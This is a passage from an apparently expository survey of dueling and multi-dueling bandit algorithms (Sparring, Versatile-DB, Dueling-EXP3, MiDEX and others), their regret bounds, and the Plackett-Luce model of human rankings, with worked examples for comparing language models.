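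Full pairwise feedback is a lot to ask of a user. Often the learner sees only the winner of the set, for example the product that a customer buys. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Battle of Bandits*, study this *winner feedback* for sets of a fixed size. It requires a *subset choice model*, a rule that gives the probability that each arm wins, since a preference matrix only covers pairs. Their *pairwise-subset choice model* averages the pairwise probabilities. Gajane (2024), in *Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits*, writes it as

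W(i | S) = (2/(m(m − 1))) Σ P(i,j),

with the sum over the other places j in the set. The probabilities add up to 1, and for m = 2 the formula gives the ordinary probability of winning a duel. It describes a simple procedure: draw two of the m places at random, hold a duel between their arms and declare the winner of that duel the winner of the set.

For the set of all three models in the first matrix, the factor in front of the sum is 1/3. A wins with probability (0.51 + 0.51)/3 = 0.34, B with probability (0.49 + 1)/3 = 0.497 and C with probability 0.163. A beats each of the others in a duel more often than not, but B is much more likely to win when all three are compared. This is because an arm's chance of winning in a set that contains every arm once is 2/K times its Borda score, and B has the highest Borda score.

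Under this procedure, an arm that would win every duel can win a set of m arms only if the draw includes it, which happens with probability 2/m. In a set of ten, it would win 20% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with a user who looks at all ten answers and picks the best. The procedure also helps explain why, in Saha and Gopalan's model, larger sets do not help the learner gather information faster than duels do, a result they call perhaps surprising. The winner of a set is the winner of a single random duel, and the learner isn't told which arm lost, so the additional arms provide little benefit.

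Gajane combines winner feedback with matrices that change from round to round. The benchmark is again the arm with the highest total Borda score, and the regret in each round is that arm's score minus the average score of the m arms played. Most earlier work on multi-dueling bandits uses a Condorcet winner, either the ordinary one or a *generalised Condorcet winner*, which is an arm that is the most likely winner of every set that contains it. The three-model example has no generalised Condorcet winner under the pairwise-subset model, because A is the most likely winner of any pair that includes it and B is the most likely winner of the full set. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the arm with the highest utility is always a generalised Condorcet winner.

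## Learning rates known for dueling and multi-dueling regret

The lowest dueling regret a learner can guarantee depends on the benchmark. With K arms and T rounds, it is of order √(KT) against the fixed arm that would have won the most duels, as in an ordinary bandit, and of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, against the Borda winner. For ten models (K) and a million queries (T), these expressions are about 3,200 and 21,500.

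### Sparring

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) describes *Sparring*, a method that runs a dueling bandit with two ordinary bandit algorithms. One algorithm chooses the left arm xₜ and the other chooses the right arm yₜ. The algorithm whose arm wins the duel receives a payoff of 1, and the other receives 0. Each then updates its strategy as if it were playing a bandit alone.

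Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, use an identity that links the regret of the two learners to the strong regret of the pair. Take any fixed arm a. If the left learner had played a in round t, it would have won with probability Pₜ(a, yₜ) instead of Pₜ(xₜ, yₜ). Its external regret against a, counted in wins, is therefore

R_left(a) = Σₜ [ Pₜ(a, yₜ) − Pₜ(xₜ, yₜ) ],

and that of the right learner is

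R_right(a) = Σₜ [ Pₜ(a, xₜ) − Pₜ(yₜ, xₜ) ].

Exactly one of the two learners wins each duel, so the subtracted probabilities add up to 1 in every round. The sum of the two regrets is

Σₜ [ Pₜ(a, xₜ) + Pₜ(a, yₜ) − 1 ] = Σₜ [ Δₜ(a, xₜ) + Δₜ(a, yₜ) ],

and half of this is the strong regret against a.

In the earlier three-model matrix, A beats B and C with probability 0.51 each, and B always beats C. If the left learner plays B and the right learner plays C, the left learner's regret relative to A is 0.51 − 1 = −0.49 and the right learner's is 0.51 − 0 = 0.51. Half the sum is 0.01, which is the strong regret of showing B and C.

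The identity turns any external-regret bound that holds for adversarial payoffs into a bound on strong regret. The bound must hold for adversarial payoffs because the left learner's payoffs depend on what the right learner does. With EXP3 on both sides, strong regret is at most √(2KT ln K), or about 6,800 for ten models and a million queries. Saha and Gaillard's algorithm, Versatile-DB, uses a version of Tsallis-INF instead and has a regret of at most 4√(KT) + 1 for any sequence of preference matrices. This bound has no logarithm but a larger constant, so it is about 12,600 in the example and falls below the EXP3 bound only when there are more than about 3,000 arms. Versatile-DB also does not require T in advance, and its regret is much lower when preferences are fixed.

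Neither bound requires a Condorcet winner. Both hold for any arm a, so they limit the von Neumann regret from the previous section. In the example, if the preference matrix stays the same, no arm can beat the overall mixture of arms shown by Versatile-DB more than about 51.3% of the time, because 12,650/1,000,000 is about 0.013. This makes the mixture an approximate von Neumann winner. Sparring amounts to self-play in a zero-sum game. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (2025) analyses this kind of self-play in general for Tsallis-INF.

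The payoff here is winning comparisons, not utility. The two learners together earn one win per round even if both always choose the worst model, so their total payoff does not measure the quality of the answers. Suppose users always pick the better of two answers, and the service always shows a model with utility 0.50. Its regret per round is 0.5 whether the best model has utility 0.51 or 0.99. Ailon and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a linear link function, under which an arm of utility u beats an arm of utility v with probability (1 + u − v)/2. Every gap in winning probability is then half the difference in utility.

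### Fixed preferences and logarithmic regret

An ordinary bandit algorithm such as UCB1 has logarithmic regret when utilities follow a fixed distribution. Ailon and colleagues conjectured that Sparring would inherit such bounds, but could not prove it. Sparring had the lowest regret in all 16 scenarios they simulated, with six arms and up to 32,000 rounds.

Neither learner faces a fixed distribution of payoffs, even when preferences are fixed. This is a problem for UCB1, which compares averages from different rounds, so an arm that the left learner tried mostly against strong opponents will look worse than it is. Ailon and colleagues worried that the two learners might keep each other performing poorly.

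They did prove bounds for two more cautious methods. Doubler divides time into periods that double in length. In each period it draws the left arm at random from the arms the right side played in the previous period, so the right learner faces a fixed distribution of opponents. This adds a factor of log T to the regret bound. MultiSBM runs K bandit learners, one for each left arm, and uses each round's right arm as the next round's left arm. Its regret is of order log T. Du and colleagues later removed the extra logarithm from Doubler's bound. They also roughly halved the leading constant of MultiSBM by passing the result of each duel to the learners of both arms.

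Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, obtained logarithmic regret for Sparring itself under the linear link. With this link, a stronger opponent lowers the left learner's payoff by the same amount for every arm. The payoffs therefore change over time while the differences between arms stay fixed, and Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret under these conditions. Their experiments showed that UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard methods for stochastic bandits, can have almost linear regret under the same conditions.

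Saha and Gaillard extended the result to any fixed matrix with a Condorcet winner a\* that strictly beats every other arm. In this setting, the opponent can change which arm looks best. In the three-model matrix, for example, A's payoff is 0.01 higher than B's against A or B, but 0.49 lower against C. The argument works because the half-sum identity removes these effects from the total.

Let Δᵢ be the gap between a\* and arm i, and let pₜ(i) be the probability that a learner plays i in round t. Leaving out smaller terms, Tsallis-INF keeps each learner's regret below

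c Σₜ Σᵢ √(pₜ(i)/t)

for some constant c, where the inner sum runs over the arms other than a\*. Strong regret R is at most the average of this bound over the two learners. It is also exactly equal to the average over the two learners of Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i)Δᵢ. Writing R as 2R − R and using the bound for 2R and the exact value for R, we find that R is at most the average over the two learners of

Σₜ Σᵢ [ 2c√(pₜ(i)/t) − pₜ(i)Δᵢ ].

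The bracketed term is at most c²/(tΔᵢ) for any value of pₜ(i). The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln T, so regret is at most about c² Σᵢ (ln T)/Δᵢ.

With Saha and Gaillard's constants, the bound is Σᵢ (4 ln T + 12)/Δᵢ plus smaller terms. If the best of ten models has a gap of 0.1 over each of the others, this is about 6,100 for a million queries and 7,800 for a hundred million. Over the same range, the bound 4√(KT) + 1 rises from 12,600 to 126,500. When the gaps are as small as 0.01, the logarithmic bound for a million queries is above 60,000, so the square-root bound is tighter. Versatile-DB satisfies both bounds without knowing whether preferences are fixed, which makes it a "best-of-both-worlds" algorithm.

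Any algorithm that performs well on all matrices with a Condorcet winner must have regret of at least order Σᵢ (log T)/Δᵢ, so the bound is optimal up to a constant. Earlier algorithms for Condorcet regret had bounds that grew with the square of K or with the inverse square of the smallest gap.

Saha and Gaillard also consider an adversary that alters the results of some duels. If the total alteration is C, the regret bound rises by at most 2C. They tested the algorithm with ten arms, flipping 20% or 40% of the results at random, and it had the lowest regret of the five algorithms compared. The corruption bound guarantees nothing in these tests because C grows in proportion to T. But random flips, such as those from careless raters, leave the Condorcet winner in place and only shrink every gap to 60% or 20% of its size. The logarithmic bound therefore still applies with the smaller gaps. In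 terms of the original gaps, its leading term grows by a factor of 1/0.6² ≈ 2.8 or 1/0.2² = 25, so learning is considerably slower but still possible.

*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) bounds total weak regret with an algorithm that first runs a tournament to find the Condorcet winner. The tournament starts with an arbitrary arm as champion and brings in the others in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each block plays a knockout contest, and its winner duels the champion. After the tournament, the learner keeps the champion in one position of each duel and tests challengers in the other. For strong regret, it plays the champion against itself instead.

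Wang and Ding count every round with non-zero regret as 1, whatever the gap. By this measure, total weak regret is at most of order (K/Δ²) log(1/Δ), and strong regret is of order K(log T)/Δ² when Δ is fixed. Here Δ is the smallest gap between any two arms, even if neither is the winner. If two losing models are identical, Δ = 0 and the guarantee fails unless the learner knows a lower bound on the winner's gaps. The regret bound for Versatile-DB depends only on the winner's gaps, so identical losing models do not make it fail.

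### Dueling-EXP3 and Borda regret

Sparring does not keep Borda regret low. Each learner's payoffs depend on the arms the other learner plays, whereas a Borda score weights all opponents equally. In the three-model matrix, Sparring with low regret ends up playing A almost all the time, which gives a Borda regret of 0.235 per round.

Saha and colleagues' Dueling-EXP3 algorithm corrects for this by estimating Borda scores from the duels. It has a learning rate η and an exploration rate γ, and starts with equal probabilities for all arms.

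1. Draw the arms xₜ and yₜ independently from the current distribution qₜ.
2. Observe the result oₜ, which is 1 if xₜ wins and 0 if yₜ wins.
3. Record an estimated score of oₜ / (K qₜ(xₜ) qₜ(yₜ)) for xₜ and 0 for every other arm.
4. Give each arm a weight equal to the exponential of η times its total estimated score, and divide by the sum of the weights. Multiply these probabilities by 1 − γ and add γ/K to each, to get the distribution for the next round.

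Suppose the service plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If it draws A on the left and C on the right, and A wins, it records 1/(3 × 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 3.33 for A. The service draws this pair less often than A against B, so it gives the win more weight.

The estimates are correct on average. The pair with arm i on the left and arm j on the right is drawn with probability qₜ(i)qₜ(j), and the division in step 3 cancels this factor. Summing over the opponents j then gives (1/K) Σⱼ Pₜ(i,j), which is the Borda score of i in Suk and Agarwal's version, which counts i among its own opponents.

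The division by the opponent's probability is what makes the regret grow faster than in ordinary EXP3. It inflates the estimates whenever the opponent is an arm that the learner rarely plays. The quantity that measures their fluctuation, the sum of qₜ(i) times the squared estimate, can reach K/γ on average in a round, compared with K for EXP3. Measured with these slightly adjusted scores, regret is at most

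γT + (ln K)/η + ηKT/γ.

The first term is the cost of playing arms at random. Reducing γ lowers this cost but raises the last term, because the estimates for rare opponents fluctuate more. The best compromise makes all three terms equal. For ten models and a million queries, γ is about 0.028 and each term is about 28,000. In general, Saha and colleagues obtain

E[R(T)] ≤ 6 (K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3),

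which is about 171,000 in the example, or 0.17 per round. Their constant covers every K from 2 upwards. Adjusting the scores exactly for K = 10 reduces the figure to about 95,000.

No algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T^(2/3). Saha and colleagues prove this with a pool in which half the arms are good and half are bad. Two arms from the same half are evenly matched. A good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9, except for one good arm, which the learner has to find, that does so with probability 0.9 + ε. The good arms then have Borda scores of about 0.7 and the bad ones about 0.3.

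A duel between two good arms is a fair coin toss, so it gives no information about which arm is best. The learner has to match good arms with arms it already knows to be bad, and each such duel adds about 0.2 to the Borda regret. Distinguishing a win probability of 0.9 from 0.9 + ε takes about 1/ε² duels for each good arm, so the search adds regret of order K/ε². A learner that does not search will probably settle on the wrong good arm and incur regret of order εT. The two regrets are equal when ε = (K/T)^(1/3), and both are then of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3). In the example, ε is about 0.02.

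In an ordinary bandit, trying a nearly optimal arm adds only ε to the regret, so the same search adds regret of order K/ε. Balancing this against εT gives a rate of √(KT).

The higher rate comes from the Borda benchmark, not from adversarial preferences, because the preference matrix in this proof never changes. Every good arm in the pool beats or ties every other arm, which makes it a Condorcet winner in the broad sense, so a learner that always plays the same good arm has no Condorcet regret. The higher rate matters in practice only if users care how two models that tie in direct comparison differ in their results against bad ones.

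If the best arm's average Borda score stays at least Δ above every other arm's throughout, regret can be logarithmic. Saha and colleagues' algorithm for this case compares random pairs until one arm is clearly ahead, then plays only that arm. Its regret is of order (K/Δ²) log(KT), and with enough rounds, every learner's regret is at least of order K/Δ². With ten arms and Δ = 0.1, K/Δ² is 1,000, while the K/Δ for ordinary bandits is 100. Dropping bad arms early would not help, because the learner still needs them as opponents.

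The power T^(2/3) also appears in more elaborate settings. *GL-LowPopArt* (2025) considers preferences that depend on features of the arms through a low-rank matrix. Its method explores for a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), then commits to the arm with the highest estimated Borda score. The low-rank structure makes the regret bound depend on the features instead of the number of arms, but the power of T is still 2/3. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026), which uses Nash social welfare to treat several users fairly, also has a regret bound with a main term of order T^(2/3).

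### Larger sets

When the learner can show m arms at once, the benefit depends on how much of the comparison it observes. Du and colleagues assume that it observes the result of every pair in the set, and that the arms have fixed utilities with a linear link. Their algorithm, MultiRUCB, keeps a list of candidate arms that could still plausibly beat every other arm at least half the time. If m or fewer candidates remain, it plays only those, even if there is just one. Otherwise it picks m of them at random, and half the time it makes sure to include its current estimate of the best arm.

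The regret of MultiRUCB is logarithmic, and the leading term of the bound is proportional to (m + 1)/(m − 1), where m is the number of arms shown together. This factor is 3 for pairs and 1.22 for sets of ten, and it never falls below 1. Larger sets therefore improve the guarantee by a factor of three at most, although ten arms shown together produce 45 comparisons. The improvement is limited because the last stage of learning may involve only two candidates, and the learner then plays just those two, however large a set it could show. In experiments with sets of up to 8 or 16 arms, MultiRUCB had lower regret than three earlier algorithms. For their tests on real search data, Du and colleagues selected 24 ranking functions with a clear order from best to worst, so these tests did not include cycles.

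With winner feedback under the pairwise-subset choice model, larger sets may not help at all, because the winner of a set is the winner of one random duel within it. Anyone with an algorithm for sets can therefore use it for duels by drawing two places at random from the set it proposes, holding that duel and reporting the winner back to the algorithm. The feedback still follows the choice model and the average regret is the same, so every lower bound for duels also holds for sets under this model. Gajane uses this argument to extend the lower bound of order K^(1/3) T^(2/3) to multi-dueling bandits.

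His algorithm, MiDEX, goes in the opposite direction and turns sets into duels. It draws two arms x and y as Dueling-EXP3 does, then fills half the places with copies of x and half with copies of y. If m is odd, a coin toss decides which arm gets the extra place. In a set of ten, 25 of the 45 pairs of places contain different arms and the other 20 contain two copies of the same arm. The probability that a copy of x wins is therefore

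(25/45) P(x,y) + (20/45) × ½ ≈ 0.56 P(x,y) + 0.22.

MiDEX inverts this formula to get an unbiased estimate of P(x,y), which it uses in place of a duel's result. Its regret is at most 8.13 (K ln K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) for any m.

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) applies the same construction to Condorcet regret. Its method, MetaDueling, lets any dueling-bandit algorithm choose the two arms, x and y, and returns the winner to the algorithm without correcting for the copies. The copies multiply every gap by the same factor β, which is 0.56 for sets of ten and always at least one half. This preserves the order of the gaps and the Condorcet winner, so the algorithm is solving a harder version of the same problem. Its true regret is 1/β times its regret in that version.

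With Versatile-DB as the underlying algorithm, regret is at most 8√(KT) + 2 when preferences change, and at most Σᵢ (64 ln T + 192)/Δᵢ plus smaller terms when the preference matrix is fixed. Both bounds match the lower bounds for duels up to constants. Akash and colleagues assume the pairwise-subset model and an arm that is the Condorcet winner in every round. The second assumption is strong when preferences change, but the first bound does not appear to need it. Versatile-DB's bound of 4√(KT) + 1 holds against any fixed arm, and the copies shrink the gaps between all pairs equally, so the same argument also bounds von Neumann regret.

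The choice model is a more serious limitation. A user who sees five copies of one answer and five of another would probably read each once and pick the better one. The number of copies would then not affect an answer's probability of winning, and MiDEX's correction would introduce an error. Akash and colleagues acknowledge that their method may waste the ability to compare more than two arms, and ask whether a Plackett-Luce structure could reduce the need for exploration.

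SA-MiDEX, an algorithm for Borda regret, begins by assuming that preferences are fixed. It first compares all pairs in turn. It then eliminates arms whose Borda scores are clearly too low, drawing opponents at random from the whole pool. Meanwhile, it checks whether any pair's results differ from those of the first phase. If they do, it switches permanently to a version of MiDEX.

SA-MiDEX needs no Condorcet winner, but it again assumes the pairwise-subset model. If preferences are fixed, its regret is of order

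K² log(KT) + K log² T + Σᵢ K log(KT)/Δᵢ²,

where Δᵢ is now the gap in Borda score and the sum runs over arms with a positive gap. For changing preferences it is of order K√(T log(KT)) + (K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3). The first phase is expensive. With ten models and a million queries it takes about 22,000 rounds, and with a hundred models it would take 2.6 million, more than the total number of queries.

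*m-Set Adversarial Bandits with Winner Feedback* (2026) replaces the pairwise-subset model with a Plackett-Luce model in which an arm's attraction is linear in its reward. The learner plays m different arms and sees the winner and the set's total reward. Regret is measured in rewards against the best set in hindsight. This brings the problem closer to external regret, but the learner no longer relies on comparisons alone.

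### Table of rates

The table gives orders of growth, without constants. Sums run over all arms except the best. Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the benchmark, measured in winning probability or Borda score, and Δmax is the largest such gap. In Wang and Ding's paper, Δ is the smallest gap between any two arms.

| Algorithm | Setting | Benchmark | Feedback | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
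| Versatile-DB (Saha and Gaillard) | Any sequence of matrices | Best fixed arm against the arms played | One duel | √(KT) | √(KT) |
| Versatile-DB | Fixed matrix | Condorcet winner | One duel | Σ (log T)/Δᵢ | Σ (log T)/Δᵢ |
| Tree-guided method (Wang and Ding) | Fixed matrix, no tied arms | Condorcet winner, weak regret counted in rounds | One duel | (K/Δ²) log(1/Δ) | None given |
| Dueling-EXP3 (Saha and colleagues) | Any sequence of matrices | Borda winner | One duel | (K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
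| Random pairs, then best arm (Borda-Confidence-Bound) | Changing matrices, lasting Borda gap Δ | Borda winner | One duel | (K/Δ²) log(KT) | K/Δ² |
| MultiRUCB (Du and colleagues) | Fixed utilities, linear link | Arm with highest utility | All pairs in a set of up to m | ((m + 1)/(m − 1)) Σ Δmax (log T)/Δᵢ² | None given |
| MiDEX (Gajane) | Any sequence of matrices, pairwise-subset model | Borda winner | Winner of m | (K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
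| MetaDueling (Akash and colleagues) | Changing matrices, same Condorcet winner, pairwise-subset model | Condorcet winner | Winner of m | √(KT) | √(KT) |
| MetaDueling | Fixed matrix, pairwise-subset model | Condorcet winner | Winner of m | Σ (log T)/Δᵢ | Σ (log T)/Δᵢ |
| SA-MiDEX (Akash and colleagues) | Fixed matrix, pairwise-subset model | Borda winner | Winner of m | K² log(KT) + K log² T + Σ K log(KT)/Δᵢ² | Σ (log T)/Δᵢ² |
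| SA-MiDEX | Any sequence of matrices, pairwise-subset model | Borda winner | Winner of m | K√(T log(KT)) + (K log K)^(1/3) T^(2/3) | K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

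## The Plackett-Luce model of human rankings

The preference matrices in the last two sections could contain almost any winning probabilities. The Plackett-Luce model derives these probabilities from the utilities of the arms, so a result about comparisons can become a result about utility. The model combines R. Duncan Luce's 1959 theory of choice with Robin Plackett's 1975 analysis of permutations. For two arms, it is the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed for paired comparisons in 1952, which Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s.

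### Luce's choice axiom

Suppose a user sees a set S of answers and picks the best one. *Luce's choice axiom* describes how the probabilities change with the set. If no probability is 0 or 1, then

P(i wins in S) = P(i wins in the full pool) / Σ P(j wins in the full pool),

where the sum runs over the arms j in S. Take a pool of three models in which A wins with probability 0.665, B with 0.245 and C with 0.090. If the service withdraws C, A's probability rises to 0.665/(0.665 + 0.245) = 0.731 and B's to 0.269. The two models share C's 9% in proportion to what they already had, so the odds of A against B are 2.72 to 1 both before and after.

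This property, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, means that the odds between two arms are the same in every set that contains both. *Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (2026), which uses the model to compare optimisation algorithms, notes that one can therefore drop a competitor from later comparisons without changing what the other ratings mean. The pairwise-subset model from the earlier sections lacks this property. In the first three-model matrix, A had odds of 51 to 49 against B in a duel, but 34 to 50 when the set also included C.

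Under the axiom, a single positive weight v(i) for each arm is enough to describe the choices from every set:

P(i wins in S) = v(i) / Σ v(j).

The weights can be the winning probabilities in the full pool or any multiple of them. In the Plackett-Luce model, arm i has weight v(i) = exp(u(i)/τ), where u(i) is the arm's utility and τ > 0 is the temperature.

### From choices to rankings

Luce also assumed that people rank a set by choosing the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Goodman and Nguyen call this assumption his Ranking Postulate and note that, together with the choice axiom, it implies the Plackett-Luce model. The probability of a ranking σ of m arms, with σ(1) at the top, is a product of m factors:

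P(σ) = ∏ₖ exp(u(σ(k))/τ) / [ exp(u(σ(k))/τ) + … + exp(u(σ(m))/τ) ].

Factor k is the probability that the user picks arm σ(k) from the arms not yet ranked. The denominator includes all m arms in the first factor but only one in the last, so the last factor equals 1.

The probabilities for A, B and C above come from utilities of 1, 0 and −1 with a temperature of 1. The weights are e ≈ 2.718, 1 and 1/e ≈ 0.368, which add up to 4.086. A comes first with probability 2.718/4.086 = 0.665. B then comes second with probability 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.731, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

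| Order | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.665 | 0.731 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.665 | 0.269 | 0.179 |
| B, A, C | 0.245 | 0.881 | 0.216 |
| B, C, A | 0.245 | 0.119 | 0.029 |
| C, A, B | 0.090 | 0.731 | 0.066 |
| C, B, A | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0.024 |

*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that the most probable ranking always lists the arms from highest to lowest utility, but users in this example produce some other order slightly more than half the time. The basic model does not allow ties, although *Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes a software package with an extension that does.

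For two arms, only the first factor matters, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a,b) = exp(u(a)/τ) / [ exp(u(a)/τ) + exp(u(b)/τ) ] = s( (u(a) − u(b))/τ ),

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the *logistic function*. It rises from 0 to 1, equals one half at x = 0, and satisfies s(−x) = 1 − s(x). The logistic function is the model's link function, the counterpart of the linear link in the previous section. A difference of one temperature unit gives the better arm odds of e to 1, or a winning probability of 0.731. Each further unit multiplies the odds by e, so A beats C with probability 0.881. Since the arm with the higher utility always wins more than half its duels, a fixed set of utilities can't produce a cycle.

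### Gumbel noise and Thurstone's model

The same rankings also arise if the user perceives each answer's utility with Gumbel noise and ranks the perceived utilities perfectly. The perceived utility of arm i is u(i) + τG(i), where the G(i) are independent draws from the standard *Gumbel distribution*, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits the result for choices from a set to Holman and Marley.

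The proof replaces scores with waiting times. If G has a Gumbel distribution, e^(−G) has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Let Y(i) be the exponential of minus the arm's score divided by τ. Then Y(i) is an exponential waiting time with rate v(i), and the highest score corresponds to the shortest wait. One can picture an alarm clock for each arm, which tends to ring sooner if the arm has a large weight. The probability that clock i rings first is

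∫ v(i) e^(−v(i)y) ∏ e^(−v(j)y) dy = v(i) / Σ v(j),

where the integral runs over all times y from zero and the product over the other arms. The integrand combines the chance that clock i rings at time y with the chance that all the others are still silent. This is Luce's rule for the first choice. Exponential waiting times have no memory, so after the first ring the remaining clocks behave as if they had just started. The next ring therefore follows the same rule for the remaining arms, which reproduces the product formula factor by factor. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, define the model through these waiting times.

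The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a similar model in 1927, but with normal noise. In the simplest version, Case V, every arm's noise has the same variance σ². If the noise is also independent, a beats b with probability Φ((u(a) − u(b))/(σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Yellott describes Thurstone's choice of the normal distribution as tentative. Thurstone wrote that other distributions might fit better, and the Gumbel distribution was practically unknown then.

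For pairs, the choice of noise distribution hardly matters. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each with probability 0.731. The logistic function then gives A a 0.881 probability of beating C, while normal noise gives 0.891. This difference would reach two standard errors only after about 4,000 duels between A and C.

Even unlimited data on pairs can't establish that the noise has a Gumbel distribution, because Yellott shows that certain other distributions, none of them natural candidates, give exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities for every pair. If users also choose from sets of three, the Gumbel distribution is the only one consistent with Luce's axiom, provided the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every arm. A model that fits duels perfectly can therefore be wrong about longer rankings. Yellott's example is a model of animal choice by the biologist Richard Dawkins,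 which fitted a large body of pair data about as well as Luce's and Thurstone's models. For three options, it implies that the chance of choosing the worst does not depend on how good the middle one is. Yellott considers this much too strong to be generally true.

Without assuming Luce's axiom, Yellott also gives a reason to prefer Gumbel noise. It seems reasonable that a person choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should be just as likely to choose coffee when offered ten identical copies of each. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only the one with Gumbel noise keeps this probability the same for every number of copies. Under normal noise, the person would choose their favourite drink more often as copies were added, because the best of many noisy scores varies less than a single score.

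The MiDEX algorithm fills a set with equal numbers of copies of two arms. If one arm beats the other in a duel with probability 0.731, one of its copies wins in a set of ten with the same probability under the Plackett-Luce model, but with probability 0.628 under the pairwise-subset model that MiDEX assumes. The Plackett-Luce probability matches the duel probability only when both arms have the same number of copies. If the service adds a copy of A alone to the three-model pool, the chance that A or its copy wins rises from 0.665 to 0.80.

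### Pairs within a longer ranking

The later results on regret depend on one property of the model. In a ranking of any set that contains a and b, the probability that a stands above b is the same as in a duel:

P(a above b) = s( (u(a) − u(b))/τ ).

In terms of waiting times, arm a ranks above arm b if a's clock rings before b's, and the other clocks don't affect which of the two rings first. The probability that a ranks above b therefore doesn't depend on the other arms. *Online Ranking* (Ailon, 2018) gives an equally short proof using the successive choices. Let X be the set of arms still unplaced when the user first picks either a or b. The probabilities of picking a and b from X are v(a) and v(b), each divided by the total weight of X. Given that the user picks one of the two, the total weight cancels, and the probability that the pick is a is v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)) for every X.

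In the table, A ranks above B in three orders, whose probabilities sum to 0.731 (0.486 + 0.179 + 0.066). Han and Xu (2023), in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*, state the general version, which they call internal consistency. If we delete any arms from a Plackett-Luce ranking, the order of the remaining arms still follows the model with the same utilities.

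A ranking of ten answers thus contains 45 pairwise results, each with the correct Bradley-Terry probability. The results are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. Three separate duels between the models in the example would produce a cycle about 13% of the time, but a single ranking cannot contain one. Only pairs with no arm in common, such as A against B and C against D, give independent results.

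The pairwise probabilities also do not determine the probabilities of whole rankings. Suppose the user ranks from the bottom up, repeatedly picking one of the remaining answers as the worst, each with probability proportional to exp(−u/τ). Every pair keeps its Bradley-Terry probability, but the order A, C, B now has probability 0.216, compared with 0.179 under Plackett-Luce. Ailon gives another model with the same pairwise probabilities, a randomised version of QuickSort that compares answers by noisy duels. In the example, it returns the order A, B, C with probability 0.492, compared with 0.486 under Plackett-Luce.

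Ranking from the top down and ranking from the bottom up give different results because the Gumbel distribution has a longer upper tail than lower tail, so a score far above average is more likely than one equally far below. Luce proved in 1959 that choices of the best and of the worst cannot both satisfy his axiom if they come from the same noisy scores, unless all arms are equally good. A service applying the model should therefore decide whether its raters look for the best answer first or eliminate the worst first. The direction makes no difference for results that use only pairs.

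### Temperature and the scale of utility

One can think of the model as a noisy channel that turns utilities into a ranking, with the temperature setting the amount of noise. The learner cannot recover some features of the utilities, however many rankings it sees.

Adding the same constant to all utilities multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels in each fraction. Utilities of 6, 5 and 4 therefore give the same ranking probabilities as 1, 0 and −1. Researchers remove this ambiguity with a convention, such as requiring the utilities to add up to zero (Han and Xu; Hajek and colleagues). The ambiguity doesn't affect external regret, which also depends only on utility differences within a round.

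Multiplying the utilities and the temperature by the same number also leaves the probabilities unchanged, since the formula contains only their ratio. For example, utilities of 0.1, 0 and −0.1 with a temperature of 0.1 give the probabilities in the table. Differences in utility can therefore be learned from rankings only in units of the temperature. Many statistical papers set τ = 1 and rescale the utilities to match, but a learner whose regret is measured in the original units of utility has to know τ or at least bound it. A fixed unknown τ multiplies the regret by a constant, so it does not affect whether regret is sublinear.

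If the temperature varies between users, it can also change which arm looks best. Suppose one user values A's answer 0.1 above B's and ranks with a temperature of 0.1, while another values B's answer 0.5 above A's and ranks with a temperature of 1. Dividing each difference by the user's temperature gives 1 in favour of A and 0.5 in favour of B, so a learner that assumes a common temperature ranks A higher, even though B's total utility is 0.4 higher.

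Even when the temperature τ is known, the rankings may provide little information about how much better one arm is than another. When τ is close enough to zero, the arm with the higher utility almost always wins, so utility gaps of 0.01 and 1 produce almost the same rankings. When τ is very large, every duel is close to a fair coin toss, and the two gaps are again hard to distinguish. The learner estimates the size of a gap from how often the worse arm wins, so it needs a temperature at which the worse arm wins sometimes, but clearly less often than the better one.

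*Fisher information* makes this precise. It measures how strongly the probabilities of the outcomes respond to a small change in an unknown quantity. Its inverse is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate. For the utility gap between two arms, one duel provides an information of

P(a,b) P(b,a) / τ².

The table below gives the values for a gap of 1 and the approximate number of duels needed for a standard error of 0.1 when the temperature is known.

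| Temperature | Probability that the better arm wins | Fisher information per duel | Duels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 22,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.166 | 600 |
| 0.4 | 0.924 | 0.438 | 230 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 510 |
| 10 | 0.525 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |

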